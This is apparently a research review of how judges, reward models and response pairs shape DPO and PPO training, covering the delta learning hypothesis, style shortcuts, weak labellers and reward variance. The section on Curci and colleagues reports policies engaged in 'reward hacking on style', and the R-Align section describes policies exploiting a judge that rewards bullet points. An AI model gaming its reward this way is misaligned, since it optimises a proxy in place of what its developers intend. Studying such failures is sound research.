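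The table has no row for the model before DPO, which makes the 0.7-point gap hard to interpret. In the experiment on the number of passes, the starting model averaged 55.7. If the judge comparison began from a similar model, GPT-4o's labels added about 1.6 points and Llama 3.1 70B's about 0.9, which makes the gap less trivial. All five judges were also capable general-purpose models, so the results may not apply to much weaker judges.

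If labels from five judges produce nearly the same policy, the policy may be learning mostly from the answers themselves, and a better judge may not be worth paying for.

### Dropping the judge altogether

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took this idea further by removing the judge. They hypothesize that a preference pair can improve a policy as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one, even if the policy could already write something as good as either. On this view, the improvement depends on the quality gap between the two answers, which they call the delta.

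Their simplest experiment measures "quality" by the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B normally writes 5.9 of them. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4, because SFT teaches a model to imitate its training examples. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, it wrote 81.1. It had learned to write more headings rather than three, and nearly every word became a heading. Training on the reversed pairs lowered the number from 5.9 to 1.1, and training on pairs with three headings in both answers left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

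The same contrast between SFT and DPO appeared with ordinary answers. Geng and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback answer written by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5.

They then rebuilt the Tülu 3 recipe without any large models. They kept its prompts and starting policy, generated one answer to each prompt with Qwen 2.5 3B and another with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and always labelled the 3B model's answer as chosen. This removed the need for GPT-4o judgments, which alone had cost about 10,000 US dollars in the original recipe, and generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation.

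| DPO data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Policy's average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers, labelled by GPT-4o | 57.5 for the 3B model | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | many models, mostly stronger | 63.0 |

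The cheap data did as well as the expensive Tülu 3 data, with both giving an average score of 66.1 when AlpacaEval 2 is excluded. The cheap data raised that average from 61.7, so the improvement probably isn't just a chattier policy scoring better on AlpacaEval 2. With AlpacaEval 2 included, the average rises from 57.2 to 63.4, and that benchmark accounts for over a third of the improvement.

For the question of judge quality, the row with GPT-4o's labels is the most useful. The size rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs, so the two sets of labels pointed in opposite directions on about one pair in five. If GPT-4o's labels were much better, the policy trained on them should have won clearly. It came out half a point behind, with similar scores on most benchmarks. (AlpacaEval 2, the only one of the eleven that a language model grades, was an exception.)

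The size rule still depends on judgment, though, because someone has to know from benchmarks that the 3B model is generally better than the 1.5B model. The rule is effectively a judge that looks only at which model wrote an answer. It is fairly accurate on these pairs, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that replacing nearly random labels helps a great deal.

### How large the gap must be

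Geng and colleagues next varied the gap. They built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and always labelled the larger model's answer as chosen. To measure the gaps, they had GPT-4o score 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, but they did not use these scores to make the labels.

The policy improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve, although a judge had selected its pairs from many models. This could explain why Lambert and colleagues' five judges gave similar results. If each judge produced pairs with an average gap above that threshold, further differences between the judges would have had little effect on the results.

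The quality of the chosen answers mattered less than one might expect. GPT-4o rated the chosen answers in the Tülu 3 data 4.44 on average and those from Qwen 2.5 3B 3.98. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model improved the policy more than SFT on answers from the 72B model, though that comparison puts SFT at a slight disadvantage because the policy had already had extensive SFT on strong data. Quality did matter at the bottom of the range, where chosen answers from the 1.5B model improved the policy less than the gap between them and the rejected answers predicted.

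Training on two of the 21 datasets made the policy worse than before training. In both datasets, the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or the 14B model. During training, the policy's probabilities for both answers in a pair fell, which the DPO loss permits. Geng and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this does more harm when both answers are much better than the policy's own, because training then makes the policy less likely to write good answers.

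### Why two weak models can teach a stronger one

Geng and colleagues prove, in the much simpler setting of *logistic regression*, that a model can learn from two models that are both worse than itself. A logistic regression model sorts points into two classes by drawing a flat boundary between them. It can be described by a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one.

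Suppose a student sorts points into two classes and labels 80% of them correctly, while one teacher labels 70% correctly and another 60%. For each point, the student trains to prefer the better teacher's label to the worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two labels cancel out and the pair has no effect. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Since the better teacher is right on ten more points out of every 100, it must be right in ten more of the disagreements than the worse teacher. The average update therefore pushes the student partly towards the correct labels, even though imitating either teacher would make the student worse.

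The rest of the update consists of the teachers' mistakes. Mistakes they share cancel out, but the others remain and harm the student if they reinforce its own mistakes. This reinforcement is rare because two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with these accuracies improve the student. But training must stop in time, because the teachers' mistakes accumulate along with the useful signal.

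The proof uses a simpler loss than DPO's and assumes that the teachers are drawn at random from all possible models with a given accuracy. Real pairs of language models are not random draws. A 3B model and a 1.5B model from the same company differ in quality, but also in traits such as response length and list formatting, and those traits differ in the same direction across prompts.

### When style gives the label away

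Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, build their criticism on exactly this point. Take any surface feature $f$ that an answer either has or lacks, such as bullet points. Let $p_f(\theta_c)$ be the share of answers with that feature from the model that writes the chosen answers, and $p_f(\theta_r)$ the share from the model that writes the rejected ones. Someone who sees only this feature, and guesses when both answers have it or both lack it, can identify the chosen answer with accuracy

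$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\left|\,p_f(\theta_c) - p_f(\theta_r)\,\right|$$

For example, suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. If the two models write independently, only the chosen answer has bullets in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs, and only the rejected answer has them in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The remaining 42% are ties, and guessing gets half of them right. Picking the answer with bullets and guessing on ties is therefore right for 49 + 21 = 70% of pairs, as the formula gives, without considering which answer is better. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because the new pairs have the same bias.

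An overall average can hide the problem. If the larger model uses more bullets in maths answers and fewer in coding answers, the two differences may cancel across the dataset, but bullet use still predicts the label within each subject. A policy can learn both patterns because it can easily distinguish maths from code.

When the answers come from many generators, a model that often uses bullet points writes the chosen answer in some pairs and the rejected one in others, so bullet points become a much weaker predictor of which answer was chosen. Curci and colleagues show that they predict nothing if selection depends only on quality and better answers aren't more likely to have bullet points. Many judges don't meet the first condition because they tend to choose long or heavily formatted answers.

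The proposition establishes that a shortcut exists, but experiments are needed to tell whether DPO uses it and whether doing so makes the policy worse. Curci and colleagues started from a dataset made for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts, replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models, and labelled the larger model's answer as chosen. For some policies, they also tried nine generators without a judge, ranking the generators by benchmark scores because size is a poor guide across different families. The table shows the change in each policy's average benchmark score, in points.

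| Policy | Many models, with a judge | One pair, no judge (mean of five pairs) | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +4.80 | −0.14 | – |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The average for OLMo2-1B-SFT covers four benchmarks, while the other averages cover seven. Its score fell by 0.14 overall, although both pairs of Qwen3 models raised it slightly, by 0.46 and 0.67. The other three pairs lowered it.

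The pairs did contain these shortcuts. In the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen answer was the longer one about 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the judged data. The OLMo 2 pairs had almost no difference in length, but formatting could still reveal which answer was chosen. On school maths problems, a simple classifier using only eleven style features, such as bold text and the marker before the final answer, scored 83% on one dataset and 100% on another. Guessing would score 50%.

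During training, the policies also learned to order the responses in the single-pair data about 27 percentage points more accurately than those in the judged data, without getting correspondingly better at the benchmarks. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking on style. The result is consistent with that interpretation, but a 32B model's answers may also be easier to tell from a 0.6B model's because they are much better.

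The comparison with judged data changes both the generators and the judge, so it can't show how much the judge contributed. The last column shows that going from one pair to nine models without a judge recovered over a third of the shortfall for Gemma2-2B and Qwen2-1.5B, less for Qwen1.5-4B, and none for Mistral-7B. The rest could be due to the judge or to other differences between the two pools of answers. Having a judge label the nine models' answers would have shown how much was due to the judge.

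The results are also hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who reported that their rule of preferring the larger model's response worked on another OLMo 2 model. The pair of Qwen 2.5 models raised OLMo 2 7B from 50.0 to 55.0, and the judged OLMo 2 data raised it to 54.8. Curci and colleagues trained the 1B version on five other pairs, without trying the one that had worked best, and found almost no improvement. Most of the other policies they trained were finished chat models, on which Geng and colleagues had also found only small improvements. The choice of generators, the size of the policy and its earlier training could each explain the disagreement. Whatever the explanation, the rule does not work with every pair of models.

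### Olmo 3 uses both

Ettinger and colleagues, including Geng, had to choose between these methods for a real release, Olmo 3. They had little choice for the reasoning model, because judged data needs a varied pool of generators and few openly available models wrote out their reasoning at the time. They therefore paired answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from Qwen3 0.6B and used no judge. SFT on the 32B model's answers lowered the average score of a 7B development model from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The improvement was largest in maths and code, but the score for following exact instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

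For the general chat model they could compare several sources of data, and the results are the best available record of how a judge and a set of pairs interact:

| DPO data for the 7B chat model | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 51.9 |
| Older OLMo 2 preference data | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and newer generators | 55.4 |
| … with some weak generators always included | 56.3 |
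| … and the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs together | 60.4 |

The team replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and brought in better generators, but the policy did not improve. Ettinger and colleagues think the new generators were too uniformly good, so that even the worst answer to a prompt was close to the best. This resembles the failure of the 72B-over-32B pairs. Once they deliberately added bad answers, the same judge produced data that was two points better, so it could already rank answers but had been given ones that were too similar.

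The last row is the strongest evidence against using only one method, although a single benchmark accounts for much of the gain. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the score was 53.6 with judged pairs, 49.5 with Qwen3 pairs and 66.9 with both. Over the other eight benchmarks, the combination beat the Qwen3 pairs by 1.0 point and the judged pairs by 1.6. The judged pairs did better on instruction following and the Qwen3 pairs on maths, so each set seems to contain something the other lacks.

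In both kinds of data, some chosen answers were much longer than the rejected ones. The gap was over 500 tokens in a fifth of the pairs (a token is a word or part of a word). For chat prompts, the team kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some benchmark scores after DPO, especially in maths, but the resulting model, which gave shorter answers, did better after the reinforcement learning that followed.

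Adding more pairs did not always help. Scores on AlpacaEval and a logic test stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on a maths competition test were still rising. Adding coding prompts lowered the coding scores, so the subject of a prompt evidently doesn't determine what the policy learns from the two answers to it.

### Judges with half a billion parameters or fewer

If the response pairs matter more than the judge, a very weak judge should be good enough. Tao and Li argued this in 2024 in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*. They trained a small model on a limited number of human preferences, had it label the remaining pairs, and trained a larger policy on those labels with DPO. The policy sometimes matched or beat one trained on human labels.

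Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) developed the method further in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. They trained labellers with 125 million and 500 million parameters as ordinary reward models, using 30% of the human-labelled pairs. On Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, these labellers agreed with people on only 63% to 69% of pairs, while labellers trained in Tao and Li's way agreed on 52% to 57%.

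Instead of treating every label alike, Afzali and colleagues multiply each pair's DPO loss by a weight that reflects the labeller's confidence:

$$C = 2\,\big(\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 0.5\big)$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the labeller's scores for the answers it prefers and rejects. The weight is 0.10 if the scores differ by 0.2, and 0.91 if they differ by 3. It restores some of the information about score differences that DPO labels normally omit.

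To grade a policy, they had a separate reward model compare its answers with those of the same model after SFT but before DPO, and counted how often DPO had improved them. Averaged over three datasets, the figures were:

| Policy | Human labels | Weak labels, Tao and Li's method | Weak labels, weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |

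It would be surprising if labels barely better than guesses were as useful as human ones, and the set-up gives a reason to doubt that they are. Before DPO, each policy went through SFT on the answers its own labeller preferred. A poor labeller would tend to produce a worse SFT model, which is easier to improve on. If each policy was graded against its own SFT model, as the description suggests, the columns have different baselines and a higher percentage need not mean a better policy. Each figure also comes from a single run, and the human labels in these datasets are noisy.

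This problem affects the finding about confidence less. With the same weak labeller, training on only the 30% of pairs it was most confident about generally gave better results than training on all of them. Weighting every pair by confidence worked better still, at 72.3% against 68.5% over six comparisons. A labeller is probably most confident when one answer is plainly better, so the method favours pairs with a large quality gap. The weak judge helps by identifying the useful pairs, and its mistakes on close pairs then matter less.

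### Which answers to pair

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what makes a pair useful for a reasoning model. They trained Nemotron-8B with DPO on solutions to maths problems, taking the rejected answers from a weak 3B model and the chosen answers from increasingly strong models, up to 49 billion parameters. As the stronger model improved, maths scores hardly changed, but science and coding scores rose steadily. A wider gap between the two models may therefore bring benefits that a test on the training subject would miss.

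They also tested whether the chosen answer has to be correct. From one model's solutions to the same 3,500 problems, they built four datasets, one for each combination of right and wrong answers as chosen and rejected. The policy scored about 71.1% in maths before training. It scored 73.0% after training on right-over-wrong pairs and 71.9% after training on wrong-over-wrong pairs. The other two datasets, including the one with wrong solutions chosen over right ones, gave scores in between.

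Lee, Zhou and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. That explains why wrong-over-wrong pairs might help, but less clearly why backwards pairs would. The backwards pairs may have improved the policy for a reason unrelated to their labels, such as a general effect of DPO on solutions of this kind. Training on randomly labelled pairs would have tested this. When Geng and colleagues reversed their own pairs of strong and weak answers, the policy got worse.

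The judge, GPT-OSS-120b, rated each solution on five qualities, such as whether every step followed from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in ratings matched or beat training on all 16,500, and the logical connection between steps was the most reliable quality to select by. As in the work on confident labellers, the judge was useful even though the labels came from a rule about model size.

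The remaining choice is whether the policy should write some of the answers itself. Lambert and colleagues compared pairs written entirely by other models with pairs in which one answer came from the model that DPO training started from. The on-policy data gave a better average, though they show this only in a chart. Geng and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.4 points when it learned to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B Llama model, and lost 0.7 points when the labels were reversed. On-policy data helps, but Olmo 3's success with Qwen3 pairs shows that DPO can work well without it.

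The labels also depend more on the judge when the data is on-policy. If both answers come from the same model, a rule based on model size can't label them. Curci and colleagues' formula gives exactly 50% for every surface feature, because each feature is equally likely to appear in either answer. Any pattern in the labels, whether in quality or style, must therefore come from the judge.

This may be why the experiments on judge accuracy seem to conflict with those on pairs. Frick and colleagues had nine reward models label answers that all came from one model, and the resulting policies ranged from clearly better than the starting point to slightly worse. Lambert and colleagues had five judges label UltraFeedback answers, which came from 17 models of very different ability, and the resulting policies were nearly identical. The two tests also differ in other ways, including who graded the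 policies and how good the judges were. Still, a developer whose answers come from both strong and weak models can probably use a cheap judge, while a developer who samples every answer from the policy has more reason to pay for a good one.

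## The view that benchmark accuracy measures the wrong thing

Developers who need a judge for on-policy answers usually consult a leaderboard such as RewardBench, whose pairs may differ greatly from those the judge will label. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) note in *RM-Bench* that benchmark builders often take the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model. Two answers sampled from the same policy tend to be much closer in quality.

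Suppose judge A is right on 95% of easy pairs and 60% of close ones, while judge B is right on 90% and 68%. On a benchmark where 90% of pairs are easy, A scores 91.5% and B scores 87.8%. But if 80% of the pairs the policy generates are close, A labels 67% of all its pairs correctly and B labels 72.4%, so a developer who chose the judge with the higher benchmark score would get less accurate labels.

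Some critics argue that accuracy is a poor measure even when it is computed on the right pairs, because it ignores which mistakes a judge makes, why it reaches a verdict and how far apart its scores are. Most of their evidence comes from online reinforcement learning, and some of it doesn't apply to DPO.

### Nine sets of labels for DPO

The most direct DPO evidence comes from Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They started with three reward models: GRM with 2 billion parameters, FsfairX with 7 billion, and INF with 70 billion, which had the top score on RewardBench in December 2025. They then corrected the two small ones for their attraction to style, using three methods that need no retraining:

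- A length penalty subtracts 0.001 from the score for every character in the answer.
- A length regression estimates how much of the score depends on length and subtracts that part.
- Their own method looks for neurons whose activations rise or fall with five surface features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt. It then holds those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values.

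This gave Shinoda and colleagues nine labellers. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a labeller scored five answers from the policy itself. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. They trained two policies, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, with DPO on each set of labels. The last four columns are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Labeller | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Llama, length-controlled | Llama, raw | Gemma, length-controlled | Gemma, raw |
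|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | – | 26.1 | 32.1 | 48.4 | 40.2 |
| GRM, 2B | 89.0 | 68.0 | 37.5 | 47.5 | 58.8 | 57.2 |
| … with length penalty | 89.1 | 68.9 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 61.5 | 50.0 |
| … with length regression | 88.7 | 68.9 | 39.8 | 47.6 | 59.9 | 55.6 |
| … with neurons held | 89.1 | 68.6 | 41.9 | 50.1 | 59.2 | 56.6 |
| FsfairX, 7B | 86.7 | 71.3 | 37.8 | 49.7 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
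| … with length penalty | 89.7 | 73.0 | 44.0 | 46.9 | 61.0 | 54.6 |
| … with length regression | 90.1 | 71.3 | 43.1 | 47.1 | 60.6 | 51.3 |
| … with neurons held | 86.8 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 51.2 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| INF, 70B | 96.6 | 75.0 | 40.6 | 49.6 | 59.0 | 61.5 |

Shinoda and colleagues conclude that average accuracy on the two benchmarks was not correlated with the policies' scores, but they give no coefficient. The correlation across the nine labellers, calculated from their figures, is between 0.14 and 0.32 for the four win rates. For their MT-Bench scores, it is −0.22 with the Llama policy and 0.45 with the Gemma policy. With only nine labellers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be distinguishable from chance, so these results are consistent with either no relationship or a moderate one. The nine labellers are also far from independent, since eight of them are versions of two models.

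Among the three unmodified reward models, however, INF is the most accurate, and its labels gave the best length-controlled win rate for both policies. INF scored ten points higher than FsfairX on RewardBench, and its labels gave win rates 2.9 and 3.7 points higher. Its advantage over GRM in win rate was 3.1 points with Llama but only 0.2 with Gemma, which is a small gain for a labeller 35 times the size.

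The corrections break the link with accuracy. GRM scores 89.13 on RewardBench both with the length penalty and with its neurons held, and the two versions are within half a point of each other on RM-Bench. But GRM chose the longer answer in 26% of the training pairs with the penalty and in 52% with its neurons held. The Llama policy trained on the second set of labels then wrote answers 40% longer than the policy trained on the first. Its raw win rate was ten points higher, but its length-controlled win rate was nearly three points lower, so which policy is better depends on the metric.

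RM-Bench shows how an average can hide such a change. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, both usually written by GPT-4o, and each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In the easy comparisons the correct answer has the richer style, and in the hard ones the incorrect answer does. FsfairX scored 88.4% on the easy comparisons and 49.8% on the hard ones. After the length regression it scored 59.6% and 80.1%. Its overall accuracy was 71.3% both times, but its errors had shifted from mostly choosing elaborate wrong answers to mostly choosing plain wrong answers.

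These results have the usual weaknesses that language models graded every policy and that the table has only one result per labeller and policy. The results still show that DPO can produce noticeably different policies from the labels of two labellers with the same benchmark accuracy.

### RewardBench 2 and PPO

In online reinforcement learning, the best-known test of this question comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and most of the prompts are questions from real users that no earlier test had included. In five of the areas, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score with two answers. The sixth area has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and the reward model must rank all of the correct answers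 above the wrong ones.

Malik and colleagues then used each of 17 reward models to train the same policy, the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, with PPO. They also ran a test without training called *best-of-16*, in which the policy writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. The PPO results are averages over nine benchmarks, and the best-of-16 results come from a slightly different set, so results are comparable only within a column.

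| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-based, ordinary labels | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tülu-based, poor on the benchmark | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Tülu-based, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

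The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. The version of Tülu 3 that trained on the same preference data with DPO scored 60.3.

In the first row, the reward models' benchmark scores span almost 19 points, while the resulting policies' scores span 1.2. The correlation between the two is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine models, and the best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score. The benchmark does identify bad reward models. Malik and colleagues made some by flipping labels in the training data, and the worst of these reduced the policy's score to 38.0. But once a reward model was reasonably good, further accuracy brought no visible benefit.

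Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several runs with different settings, which may have narrowed the differences between reward models. A reward model that improved the trained model for a while and then made it worse would look as good as one that kept improving it.

The last row is the most surprising because its three reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking from the policy's own answers, yet PPO with them improved the policy only slightly. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a difference in lineage. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, but different teams post-trained them differently, so the mismatch is milder than one between model families. The PPO test excluded reward models from other families, such as Qwen, because PPO is harder to run when the reward model and the policy tokenize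 text differently.

Malik and colleagues did not establish why lineage matters. PPO gradually moves the policy towards answers unlike its original ones, and perhaps a reward model from the policy's own lineage scores those new answers more reliably. This would explain why the Llama-based models did well on the policy's original answers but badly in training.

If that explanation is right, DPO should be affected less, because the judge labels only the original answers. Picking the best of 16 answers is close to what a judge does for DPO when it chooses among samples from the policy. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results, a much stronger correlation than any in the PPO experiments. This result needs some caution because the 113 models ranged from very poor to very good, which makes a high correlation easier to get, and because best-of-16 involves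 no training.

The DPO experiments also give little sign that shared lineage between judge and policy matters. Shinoda and colleagues compared labels from GRM, which descends from Gemma, and FsfairX, which descends from Llama. Their Gemma policy had a higher length-controlled win rate with GRM's labels but a higher raw win rate with FsfairX's. GPT-4o labelled DPO data for Tülu 3 without any apparent trouble, though the two models are unrelated.

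### Correct verdicts for bad reasons

Two judges can have almost the same accuracy and still train very different policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a specialised judge, and found that their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train Qwen3-8B with PPO, giving a reward of +1 when the judge preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy kept improving on outside benchmarks, but with RRM-32B its performance collapsed.

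Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the explanations the judges write before giving a verdict. In one of their examples, a user says a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and uses bullet points, and the other is a cold paragraph about anxiety and the amygdala. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic answer but gives the bullet points as its reason.

To measure this, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for every test pair. It worked from the gold label or, where human annotators had left comments, from those comments. It then checked whether each judge's own explanation had identified the decisive difference between the answers. This gives two measures over $N$ pairs:

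$$\text{label accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct verdicts}}{N}, \qquad \text{fidelity score} = \frac{\text{correct verdicts with a matching reason}}{N}$$

On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments, Qwen3-14B gave the correct verdict on 74.1% of pairs. Its reason failed the check on 40% of those, which leaves a fidelity score of 44.5%. RRM-32B gave the correct verdict on 74.7% of pairs, but its reason failed on 59% of those, so its fidelity score was 30.6%.

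Lai and colleagues compared both measures with the average performance of the policies each judge had trained:

| Benchmark | Correlation with label accuracy | Correlation with fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 |
| Human preferences from PPE | 0.220 | 0.963 |

They do not state how many judges these figures cover. Their description fits seven: RRM-32B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and four judges trained from the two Qwen3 models. They list the training results in full for the six other than RRM-32B.

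The contrast in the table depends heavily on one judge, RRM-32B, for which label accuracy was seriously misleading. Across the other six judges, the HelpSteer3 correlation is 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for the fidelity score. The fidelity score also has the higher correlation on the other two benchmarks, but six judges are too few to show that it is the better predictor.

Results from the trained judges are somewhat better evidence. When Lai and colleagues rewarded the 14B judge only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its fidelity score fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. (Chen and colleagues' judge lost accuracy on individual criteria in the same way.) The policy trained with Lai and colleagues' judge averaged 59.4, barely above the 59.1 with the untrained judge. When they rewarded the judge only if its verdict and reason were both correct, its fidelity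 score reached 54.0% and the policy averaged 61.7. The judge's accuracy also rose, to 76.3%, which may explain part of the policy's improvement.

Another reason for caution about the fidelity score is that it measures agreement with the decisive difference that Gemini 3 Pro identified, and a judge may have a sound reason that Gemini missed. Lai and colleagues compared Gemini's checks with human checks on 53 examples and found good agreement, with an F1 score of 0.90.

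A judge's reasons have no direct effect on DPO, because two judges that give the same verdicts on the same pairs produce the same training file. Bad reasons do harm only when they lead to wrong verdicts on other pairs. A judge that picked the sympathetic answer for its bullet points will probably mislabel a pair in which the cold answer has the bullet points. In PPO, the policy can produce more answers of that kind as it learns that bullet points raise its reward, whereas the number of such pairs in DPO is fixed before training starts. The fidelity score could still help a developer choose a DPO labeller by indicating how a judge will do on unfamiliar pairs, but Lai and colleagues tested it only with PPO.

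### How far apart the scores are

Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that online reinforcement learning also depends on the distance between the scores. The quantity in their theory is the *reward variance*, the spread of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt:

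$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

They analyse *policy gradient* methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, and ask how long training takes to raise the true quality of the policy's answers by a given amount. They prove that if the reward variance is low for the starting policy, both the reward and the true quality rise slowly.

The reason is visible in the gradient. Leaving out the penalty for drifting from the reference model, it is

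$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's answers to that prompt. Each answer moves the policy in proportion to how far its score is from the average. If all the scores are close to the average, the policy hardly moves.

Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often, one bad and two good, and the third is slightly better than the second. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. It ranks every pair correctly, but the variance of its scores is only 0.00007. Another scores them 0, 1.0 and 0.9. It ranks one of the three pairs wrongly, but the variance is 0.2, about 3,000 times as large. With the same training settings, the policy will learn to avoid the bad answer far sooner from the second reward model, whose one mistake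 does little harm because the two good answers are almost equal.

In this example, multiplying the first model's scores by 50 would solve the problem, so comparing reward models by their reward variance is fair only when they share a scale. Scaling helps less when a reward model barely distinguishes the policy's answers, because it magnifies noise along with the signal.

Razin and colleagues conclude from the proof that a more accurate reward model isn't necessarily better for training, because accuracy and variance can vary independently. They also conclude that the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another, because the variance depends on which policy's answers are being scored. On this view, no single leaderboard ranking can be right for every policy.

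### Tied rewards

Variance is lowest when several answers get the same score, which happens often when a judge marks each item on a checklist true or false. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the judge checks an answer against a list of weighted criteria, and the total becomes the reward for GRPO. The paper compares true/false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10.

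They illustrate the problem of ties with eight answers to one prompt, whose rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The eight answers form 28 pairs, and 15 of these (53.6%) are ties between answers with a reward of 0.8. The average reward is 0.675, so each of the top six answers is 0.125 above it and the other two are 0.075 and 0.675 below it. Standard GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.26, which gives advantages of about +0.47, −0.28 and −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the worst answer but not which of the top six is best. If all eight had scored 0.8, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

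Zhang and colleagues used two judges to train two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, and tested them on four sets of medical and scientific questions. When the judges gave true/false verdicts, 26% to 38% of the pairs were tied, depending on the policy, the judge and the subject. Ratings reduced the ties in every case. The policies trained on ratings had the better average score in 10 of the 16 comparisons. That is weak evidence by itself, since 16 coin tosses produce 10 or more heads about 23% of the time.

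The results with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, are more persuasive. Its ratings won seven of eight comparisons, even though in all four settings they agreed with the gold labels less closely than its true/false verdicts did. This is the study's clearest case of a less accurate judge training a better policy. However, the two accuracy figures are not quite comparable, because a true/false verdict is either right or wrong, while a rating one point away from the gold score counts as 90% right.

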